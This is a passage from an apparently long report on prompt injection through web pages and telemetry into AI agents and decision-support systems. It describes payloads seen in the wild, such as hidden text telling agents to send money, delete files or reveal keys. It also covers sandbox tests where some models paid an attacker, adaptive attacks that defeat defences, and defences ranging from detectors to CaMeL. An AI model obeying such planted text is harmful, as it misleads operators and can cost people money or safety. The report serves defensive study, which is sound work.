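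Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts behind this figure, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The editions also vary in size, from 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it corrected for this. The rise justifies repeating the scan, but three months of growth from an unknown starting point can't support a forecast.

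In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include text on live websites with instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete files, or hand over a secret key. The instruction to delete files was visible on the page, while the other two were hidden in page code. Milder examples included instructions to write a poem about corn and to repeat the word "cows" in any summary of the page.

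The text that included the request for the key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the secret that players try to find, so this page may have been part of a game. Sewani's examples show that people are writing such text, but he selected the ten cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. He also doesn't name any victims.

Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites points to organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found much more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases, but no evidence of coordination. People copy popular phrases from each other, which would produce the same pattern.

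*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the case most like decision support. The page for a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to influence an AI system that reviews advertisements. Some of the text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the content. False claims of approval worked well against gpt-4o-mini in the log experiments.

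Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. The page is good evidence that a scammer tried to bypass review, which is more than the pranks and experiments show, but there is no evidence that any system approved the advertisement because of the hidden text.

### Zscaler's payment test

Zscaler, also a security company, tested real hostile pages on working agents. Its report *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as software documentation. The attacker used hidden text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by paying $3 for a licence, or a similar sum in cryptocurrency. As in the experiments on agents that diagnose faults, the attacker gave a false cause and a harmful remedy.

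Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real money. Of the 26 models it tried, 4 (15%) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This percentage is not an attack success rate. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so a model that paid once in ten attempts could have been counted in either group.

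The payments happened only in Zscaler's sandbox, although the company describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received real money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that this money came from earlier schemes. The site also showed its payment request to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent sent it.

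Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the price may have been set low to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts. Zscaler could not check this in its test because it had given its agent no spending limit.

A second test used a site that imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and carried hidden text describing it as the official site. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none of the 26 accepted the fake one as real. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. An independent source also helped models reject false information in the power grid experiment.

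### What a web crawl cannot count

A crawler such as Common Crawl records what websites send to their visitors. In the Gemini attack, the attacker sent the hostile text to the server in a request, and it ended up in the customer's private log. Similarly, a crawler could visit the pumping station's login page every day without seeing the user names that strangers had typed into it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 7,887 planted texts in HTTP headers that websites had sent out, whereas the Gemini case involved headers that had been received. The planted texts could still reach a model through telemetry if a security team scanned the internet and asked a model to summarise the replies. The study did not look for systems that work this way.

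None of the reports on attacks in use includes a count of attacks from private logs. A company can search its own logs, a cloud provider could search those of many customers with their permission, and researchers could run decoy servers to record what strangers send. Such searches would turn up false alarms. Only 43% of the phrase matches in Common Crawl were real attempts, and a search for set phrases would again miss misleading explanations.

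The counts from the web measure only planted text, and even a perfect count would not show how many attacks succeeded. Suppose outsiders plant 10,000 texts in utilities' logs. If models read 1,000 of them and follow 1.6% of those, as in the web experiment, 16 answers will be wrong. If operators act on a quarter of those answers, 4 attacks will succeed. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 1.6%.

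### No confirmed attack through physical sensors

None of these reports documents a real attack on a language model through physical sensor telemetry, either by planted text or by falsified readings. The reports cover research on web pages and cloud software that included no search for such attacks, so their absence is little evidence that none have occurred.

Such attacks may be rare because attackers have easier options. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile and have tended to regard indirect prompt injection as exotic and difficult. Someone who can falsify a plant's readings has often broken into its network already and may be able to do damage without deceiving a model. This argument is weaker for free text such as technicians' notes, because a dishonest contractor could write a false note without breaking into the network.

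There may also be few systems to attack. Emerson's agents for power and water plants date only from 2026, and the California ISO's pilot searches documents, not sensor readings. For industrial plants, this explanation has the most direct support, but it is less convincing for computer logs because Microsoft and AWS already sell agents that read them.

The third possibility is that attacks happen but nobody recognises or reports them. Gemini did not show the hostile text unless the user asked for details. At the pumping station, an operator who trusted the false note and raised the pump speed would seem to have made an ordinary mistake, and investigators might blame a faulty sensor. If the utility discovered an attack, it might prefer not to disclose it.

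The lack of reports would be even less informative if few systems were in use and attacks were poorly detected. Suppose 50 plants used such assistants for a year and reported no attacks. If they would have noticed and reported every attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be 6 attacks a year per 100 plants. If they would have noticed and reported only one attack in ten, the limit would be 60.

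Utilities could make undetected attacks easier to find by storing each answer with the exact context the model was given. After a bad recommendation, an investigator could then see whether the model had read a technician's note, who had entered it, and whether the readings at the time supported it.

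## Tests of defences

Developers protect language models from hostile text in four main ways. They mark the text as untrusted, train the model to rank instructions by source, screen the text with a detector, or keep it away from the part of the system that makes decisions. AIOpsShield takes the last approach for web application telemetry. Most tests of the more general defences use emails, bank payments and similar data. These tests help compare the defences but do not show how often an attack through telemetry would succeed.

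Two recent comparisons used the AgentDojo benchmark. He and colleagues, who developed the training method PIPETTE, tested defences on Qwen3-4B and averaged the results of five attacks. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini against one attack. In the table, usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3-4B | Usefulness, Qwen3-4B | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Usefulness, GPT-4o-mini |
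|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 61.9% | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Spotlighting (marking) | 29.1% | 57.7% | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| Sandwiching (marking) | 17.1% | 60.8% | 14.7% | 63.2% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 65.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 63.9% | 0.9% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL (separation) | 1.7% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| AgentSys (separation) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.8% | 64.4% |

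In both studies the researchers' own defence gave the best balance of security and usefulness, so independent tests would be valuable. The attacks in the table were also static. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

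### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around outside text, or encodes it, so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both are easy to add because they only change the prompt, and they work with any model.

Spotlighting did little to protect Qwen3-4B, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the success rate of a plain override from 25.2% to 17.4%, but the rate barely changed, from 46.2% to 45.7%, when the planted text imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. This helps explain the weak results, because spotlighting also relies on markers and can hardly protect a model that mistakes forged conversation markers for real ones.

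Sandwiching, which puts the operator's question after the log, roughly halved the attack success rate in both studies and reduced usefulness by about one percentage point at most. It may help because planted text has tended to work best near the end of the material.

Neither method is designed to stop a misleading explanation or a false measurement.

### Training models to rank instructions

Many developers train models to give some sources priority over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's order, which puts the system prompt first, then the application's developer, the user and finally tool results. Telemetry normally arrives as a tool result, so it has the lowest priority.

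They define the ranking with sets of replies. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the replies that the higher-ranked sources allow, and *C*ᵢ the replies that satisfy the next source's instructions. The model should then choose from

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system prompt at the pumping station requires the summary to include every active alarm, and the technician's note contains an instruction to omit alarms. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the note. But if the system prompt only asks for a short summary, one without alarms satisfies both. A rule to ignore the note only when it conflicts with the system prompt, taken literally, would then allow the model to follow the planted instruction. Developers therefore have to specify what a summary must contain.

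Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word. A second model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model in training and revised it. A short program then checked whether the reply had obeyed the higher-ranked source. Because the tasks were simple, a failure probably meant that the model had ranked the sources wrongly, not that it lacked the ability to do the task.

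When people then attacked the model and adapted to its replies, it obeyed the higher-ranked source 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before training. The training barely changed the model's science and mathematics scores, but its win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's effort. *PIPETTE* tested GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, which is open and was trained to rank instructions. An automated attacker that could rewrite its text up to 248 times per case succeeded in 92.5% of 40 cases. Further training with PIPETTE reduced the success rate to 10%.

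Training can also reduce usefulness more than it did for GPT-5-Mini. On the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, a training method called SecOPD reduced the same attacker's success rate from 70% to 30%, but also lowered usefulness from 93.8% to 84.5%. PIPETTE reduced the success rate to 5% and left usefulness at 92.8%.

Even perfect ranking would not stop a misleading explanation. A note that only claims the sensor reads too low contains no instruction, so every reply satisfies it. *C*ᵢ is then the set of all replies, and the rule has no effect.

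### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that examines text before the main model reads it. PIGuard greatly reduced attack success in both studies. Another detector, PromptGuard, was less consistent. With PromptGuard on Qwen3-4B, 0.2% of attacks succeeded when the planted text imitated conversation markers, but 31.2% succeeded when it used details of the agent's tools.

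How much a detector reduces a system's usefulness depends largely on what the system does after a warning. When the detectors that He and colleagues tested flag a record, they discard all of it, including the genuine data. Under attack, an agent completed 33.8% of users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% with no defence. In tests by Wen and colleagues, PIGuard also reduced usefulness by 20 points when there was no attack, although it caused no reduction on Qwen3-4B. The two teams may have set PIGuard up differently.

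Discarding whole records would be especially unwise in a security log. An outsider could put an obvious injection phrase in the user name of a failed login, and the detector would remove the evidence of the login along with the phrase. A safer system would withhold only the suspicious field, keep the time and network address, and show the operator a warning.

False alarms are a bigger problem for telemetry than for email because there are so many records. A utility with 700 stations like the example would collect about a million records a day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise

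1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

If 10 of those records were hostile and the detector caught 9 of them, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, staff would spend about 84 hours a day checking them all.

A measured false-alarm rate can be uncertain. Koutidis and colleagues found one false alarm among 1,000 harmless log lines, or 1,000 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 5,600 per million.

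Detectors do not need to screen numbers. If the million records contained only 2,000 new pieces of free text, screening only that text would produce about two false alarms a day. Some would probably come from legitimate repair notes, because technicians often write instructions to one another, such as to check a valve or reset an alarm after a test. Misleading explanations can look like ordinary notes, and two of the three detectors in the AIOps experiments missed every such explanation.

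### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data, and writes a short program. The other model reads outside data but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

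Suppose the operator asks why the pressure is low. The planning model might write a program that fetches the past hour's readings and the latest note, has the other model summarise them, and displays the summary. An instruction in the note to raise the pump speed would have no direct effect, because the program has no step that changes the pump speed.

The interpreter can also enforce rules about where data may go. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that changes an email recipient's address. Even if the plan includes sending an email, the interpreter can block private data from going to the new address. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such rules because the results would have depended on which rules they chose.

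Researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attacked cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without the CaMeL defence and 0.2% with it. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL used boundary laundering, in which one agent passes untrusted data to another as part of a request. The researchers then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and hid the data from the receiving agent's planner. No attack succeeded after these changes.

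Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these tests cannot show how much CaMeL would protect it from stronger attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured CaMeL's effect on usefulness with AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about industrial equipment. In one task, the agents had to find which sensors on a chiller could help detect an overheating compressor. These tests included no attacks, but their data resemble a pumping station's much more than emails do. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Separating the two channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

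Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before the agent read any data. This seriously limits fault-finding. An engineer who finds low pressure and high flow will look for a leak, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner anticipated those readings. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested equipment or period and returned data for something similar, and the rest of the plan sometimes went ahead with the wrong data.

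Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness differ widely. In the AgentDojo comparisons, usefulness fell by about 4 points with Qwen3-4B and 34 with GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason for the difference is that the planner requires the format of each tool's reply in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions and found that CaMeL was not reasonably useful without them.

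CaMeL does not stop misleading explanations or false measurements. Outside data cannot add steps to the plan but can determine which planned steps the agent takes. If the plan is to recommend an alarm reset for a faulty sensor and a repair crew for a burst main, a false note saying the sensor is faulty can still lead to the alarm reset.

AgentSys allows the agent to change its plan as it works. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs and their types. A temporary agent reads the tool's reply and returns only those fields, so the rest never enters the main agent's context. Planted text would otherwise stay there for the rest of the task. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first round and 5.9% when it arrived in the third.

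AgentSys kept the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini below 1% with no loss of usefulness, but it used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL used more than seven times as many. An automated attacker that repeatedly refined its text raised the success rate against AgentSys to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks.

The defence's main weakness is its text fields. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a field meant for a person's name can also hold an instruction. The main agent accepts any reply in valid JSON, so the declared types guide the temporary agent but don't strictly limit what it returns. A telemetry system could be stricter. For example, if a conventional program accepted only a pressure from 0 to 10 bar and one of three pump states, no sentence could reach the main agent by this route.

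### Repeated attempts

An outsider who can write to a log can try many times, so even a 1% success rate would give 100 independent tries a 63% chance of at least one success. If a test finds zero successes in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent tries would have a 33% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, because a model tends to give the same reply to the same text in the same context. Suppose the 1% success rate means that one system in 100 always accepts the hostile text and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends the text 100 times to one system still has only a 1% chance of success.

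One try can also affect the next. A hundred failed logins might prompt staff to block the attacker, making later tries less likely to succeed. But if the system saved one planted text in an incident summary, the model might read it again the next day, giving the attacker another chance. The 63% figure illustrates the risk behind small percentages, but these effects make it unreliable as a forecast.

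A utility can reduce the number of tries an attacker gets by replacing similar records with a count before the model reads them. For example, one line reporting 100 failed logins from the same address gives the model the important fact without 100 copies of the attacker's text.

### What a signed record can prove

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who could have altered it. The format He and Yu published in August 2026 shows how much of that record a telemetry system can verify.

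Programs using the format record changes of state, measurements, relationships between components and periodic snapshots. Each record has a defined type, a source, a time and a place in a sequence. The programs group records into batches and sign each batch with a secret key. Each batch also contains the previous batch's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A collector checks the signature and sequence before storing each batch, and regularly sends a signed hash of the latest batch to a separate store.

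Altering, removing or reordering a stored record breaks the signature or the chain of fingerprints. Deleting the newest batches would leave the rest of the chain intact, but the separate store would show that later batches had existed. He and Yu made 500 changes of these kinds, and their software detected all of them.

The same checks help distinguish a period without alarms from missing data. If the pumping station's records contain no low-pressure alarms between 2 and 3 a.m., the pressure may have been normal, or an intruder may have deleted the alarms. A study by He and Yu tested agents on cases in which one program had failed and a neighbouring one was healthy. The agents wrongly blamed the healthy program in 26.7% of cases with ordinary telemetry and in none of 60 cases with the new format.

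A verified record may still be false, because the signature can prove that the pump controller's key signed a reading of 4.20 bar, but not that the water was at that pressure. If someone has tampered with the sensor's pipe, the controller will still sign the false reading. He and Yu state that their guarantee does not cover compromised devices, stolen keys, a dishonest collector or events that no program recorded. These limits also apply to signed notes.

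Provenance is most useful for comparing sources. Two matching pressure readings are stronger evidence if separate devices signed them than if both came through the same gateway.

Injection trials by He and Yu used faults in a hotel-booking site and an online shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 39 of 50 planted instructions in ordinary text logs and 31 of 50 in structured logs, but none in the new format, which keeps typed records separate from free text. The typed records account for most of this result, because the agent never opened the free text in 48 of the 50 trials. Only two trials tested the warning markers around that text, so the markers' value is still uncertain.

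Signatures add less than a byte per record on average. The greater burden is on developers, who have to make their programs produce typed records. The maker of an old pump controller might never do this. The utility could put a gateway beside the controller to sign its readings, but the gateway would also sign any false reading it received.

### The pumping station redesigned

The utility can use these ideas to protect its decision-support system. The redesign below is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The table shows what the model receives after the water main bursts, with the flow meter and extra pressure meter that the utility has added.

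| Information | Original context | Redesigned context |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Device name of up to 64 characters | PS-047 |
| Pressure | 1.10 bar | 1.10 bar |
| Other pressure meter | Not installed | 1.14 bar |
| Flow | Not installed | 95 litres a second, above normal |
| Pump state | Running | Running |
| Alarm | Alarm description | Low-pressure code |
| Technician's note | Full text | One new note, content withheld |

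The utility first uses typed fields, so the serialiser passes on only numbers within the permitted range and states from a fixed list. It replaces any other value with an error code. This stops planted instructions and misleading explanations in those fields, but not a false measurement of 4.20 bar, which is a valid number. The model also loses any information the engineers did not anticipate. If a new controller reports that its pump is "priming", the model receives an error code until someone adds that state to the list.

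An identifier then replaces the device name, which stops the same two attacks from entering through the name but does not stop false measurements. The name may have contained useful information, such as the fact that the pump is only a backup, and without it the model might recommend an unnecessary repair. The utility can put that fact in a typed field, and the operator's screen can add the full name after the model has answered.

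If a conventional program calculates the alarms and displays them directly to the operator, a planted instruction can't hide an alarm by changing the summary. A misleading explanation might still convince the operator that the alarm is false, and a false reading of 4.20 bar would prevent the alarm. Fixed limits also adapt less to circumstances than a model could. For example, an alarm set to go off below 2 bar might do so every morning when the town uses a lot of water.

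The utility compares readings from independent sensors to detect false measurements. The other pressure meter has its own controller and network connection. If each meter has a typical error of 0.1 bar, the difference between their readings has a typical error of √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14 bar. A threshold of 0.28 bar would cause false alarms in about 5% of checks, or 72 a day at one check a minute. Raising it to 0.6 bar would reduce this to about one a month, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

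A false reading of 4.20 bar would differ from the other meter by about 3 bar, far above either threshold. An attacker could still shift one reading by perhaps half a bar without detection, or falsify all the readings so that they agreed. The comparison also helps expose the misleading explanation, because a badly calibrated sensor would not explain a low reading on the other meter or a high flow. The comparison does not stop planted instructions. The utility has to buy and maintain more equipment, and staff have to investigate disagreements between meters caused by ordinary faults.

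The operator's screen now shows the technician's note, with the time and the account that submitted it, but the model that makes the recommendation does not receive the note's text. This keeps instructions planted in the note from reaching the model and prevents the model from repeating a misleading explanation as its own conclusion. The operator may still believe the explanation, and the change does not protect against false measurements. Reading notes also takes the operator's time, and the model can no longer connect a grinding noise noted on Tuesday with a gradual loss of pressure.

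The utility might try to recover some of that information by having a separate model sort notes into categories, as AgentSys might. If that model chose from 8 types of problem and 16 components, each note could carry at most log₂(8 × 16) = 7 bits, far too few for a written instruction. But "calibration fault" and "pressure sensor" would be enough to convey the false diagnosis. If the utility passes these categories to the model that makes recommendations, it should label them as unverified claims and include the readings from the other meters.

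Finally, the model has no direct authority to act. Bilal and colleagues separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out, and require every change to pass checks that the agent cannot bypass. At the pumping station, the model may read data and propose a pump speed, but only a person can approve it. None of the three attacks can change the pump speed through the model alone, though all three can still lead to bad advice if they get past the other defences. Requiring approval may also delay repairs, particularly at night when few staff are on duty.

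A conventional program could also block any increase in pump speed while pressure is low and flow is high, which is the usual pattern of a burst main. Firefighters drawing water from several hydrants can produce the same pattern, but the town then needs more water, so the operator would need a way to override the block.

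## Experiments on human review of machine advice

At the redesigned pumping station, an attack cannot change the pump speed through the model unless an operator approves the change. This approval step protects the town only if the operator notices when the model's advice is wrong.

People often fail to notice bad machine advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and disregard evidence against them. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described this bias, and others later found it among doctors who used decision-support software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. If they are right, an operator handling ten alarms is more likely to accept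 a summary unchecked than an operator handling one.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when an operator raises the pump speed because a summary wrongly reports a faulty sensor. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to, as when an operator does nothing because the summary leaves out a low-pressure alarm. A log summary that leaves out an attack can cause an omission error without giving the reader any false statement to doubt.

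### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

The most direct evidence on wrong advice from language models comes from medicine. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, planned a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

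In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

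These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors had no effect on the other cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the three that had them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect the help that correct advice gave the control group rather than harm from the errors. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice is harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

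Experienced reviewers are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The study did not involve a language model, but its run of correct suggestions followed by some wrong ones resembles an attack on a working system more closely than Qazi and colleagues' trial does. An operator who has read months of accurate summaries has little reason to suspect the one that contains the attacker's explanation.

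### What reviewers can do outside an experiment

People don't always adopt a machine's mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed samples with the help of an AI model that was not a language model. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 cases of harm from adopting an error. However, these were the model's ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose a mistake that suits the circumstances and looks convincing.

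A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the model's text. The trial doesn't show how physicians would have responded to planted errors.

Reviewers also have information that the model lacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks, for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager's language model kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, but the staff knew that these were scheduled backups.

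An operator at the pumping station can also inspect the equipment. Physicians working from a written case could not examine the patient, so the trials may understate how well an operator could check a diagnosis.

But the operator has to decide to look. In almost all the interviews, Thurner and colleagues' participants rated over-reliance on the model as the highest of five risks. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One manager said that people who find that the tool works start skipping the review, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

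The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, much longer than an analyst may spend on an alert. Half of the recommendations shown to the affected group were wrong, which might also have made those physicians suspicious. Analysts in a busy control room could miss more errors because they may have less time and see wrong advice less often.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. The diagnostic agents that added true details to an attacker's false explanation made this problem worse.

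### Studies with security staff

No published trial appears to have given professional security analysts deliberately wrong advice from a language model and measured what they did. The studies described here also did not include plant operators or engineers.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested people without professional experience. One group of 34 classified emails as phishing or legitimate with help from Llama2-7B, and another of 24 looked for intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4. Working with the model improved performance on both tasks. Participants were also more willing to accept an answer that sounded definite, whether or not it was correct, which amplified their errors when the model was wrong. The intrusion task had only two samples with the model and two without, too few to estimate how often this happens.

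*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot with 149 novices. Accuracy rose by 7%, and tasks took less time. Microsoft tested its own product without blinding, and an average gain doesn't show how the novices responded when the product was wrong.

Professional analysts seem to keep the final decision for themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. They mainly wanted help with making sense of events, interpreting telemetry and improving their writing. This is only partly reassuring, because an analyst who relies on the model to interpret telemetry may make every decision and still base it on an attacker's misleading explanation of the log.

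### Whether citations to the records help

A decision-support system can cite the records behind its answer so that the operator can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians used such citations. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin conditions. After giving an answer unaided, the physician saw Llama-4 Scout's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

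Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Their judgement of the citations was closely associated with whether they changed their minds.

| Decision | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
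| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In the 23 cases where wrong advice seemed to have support, the physicians had already written down the correct answer, but they abandoned it in 15. Recording a diagnosis before reading the machine's is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, and nobody saw the system's answer without them. A physician who was already wavering may have judged the passages more generously. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

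Citations could mislead an operator even more easily after an attack. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong medical answer, so a very careful reader might have noticed the lack of support. At the pumping station, however, the technician's note does state that the pressure sensor reads too low, so a citation to it would be accurate, and an operator who opened the note would find what the summary claimed.

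The citation would at least show that the diagnosis came from a note rather than a measurement. It is unclear whether this would make people more careful, because Chanda and colleagues withheld the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge only the text.

### How much the citations leave out

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measures how completely agents gather and cite evidence. The benchmark contains synthetic logs of reconstructed intrusions, hidden among normal activity. An agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the intrusion. It searches the logs and submits a report that cites individual records.

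The researchers counted an attack action as supported only if the cited records together established it. For instance, establishing that the web server created a file may require two records, one showing that process 412 created the file and another showing that process 412 was the web server. They called an action recoverable if the available logs contained enough evidence to establish it.

On average, eleven models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of recoverable actions, but the citations attached to the activities in their reports supported only 25.0%. For about 19% of recoverable actions, the models found enough evidence but did not cite enough of it.

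Some models did much better than others at gathering evidence. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of recoverable actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. The starting leads alone provided enough for 16.4%. The main comparisons used only ten of the benchmark's 56 scenarios, so the figures could change with a different selection.

*APTInvestBench* tested the quality of investigations, not prompt injection, and no human reviewers read the reports. Its results still matter for human review, because an analyst who followed every citation would find sufficient evidence for only a quarter of the actions the logs could establish.

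Reports with similar scores can also omit different events. When the researchers removed the network logs and kept the logs from individual computers, citation coverage of the actions recoverable in both conditions fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions supported in the earlier reports were no longer supported, while the new reports covered other actions that the earlier ones had missed. If ordinary reports vary this much, an analyst has little reason to treat a missing event as a sign of an attack.

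*It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites further evidence of this problem from a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Fully automated summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts produced with a model were easier to read and could reduce the analysts' effort.

### Interface measures that researchers have tested

A warning beside the advice can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three models from different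 families.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 14 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the gain. The traffic light might also work less well against prompt injection, because the researchers put the errors in the recommendations, whereas an attacker puts hostile text in the evidence. If all the rating models read the same false note, each could give the false diagnosis a green light.

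*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining a recommendation about a security alert. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged four alerts with every kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
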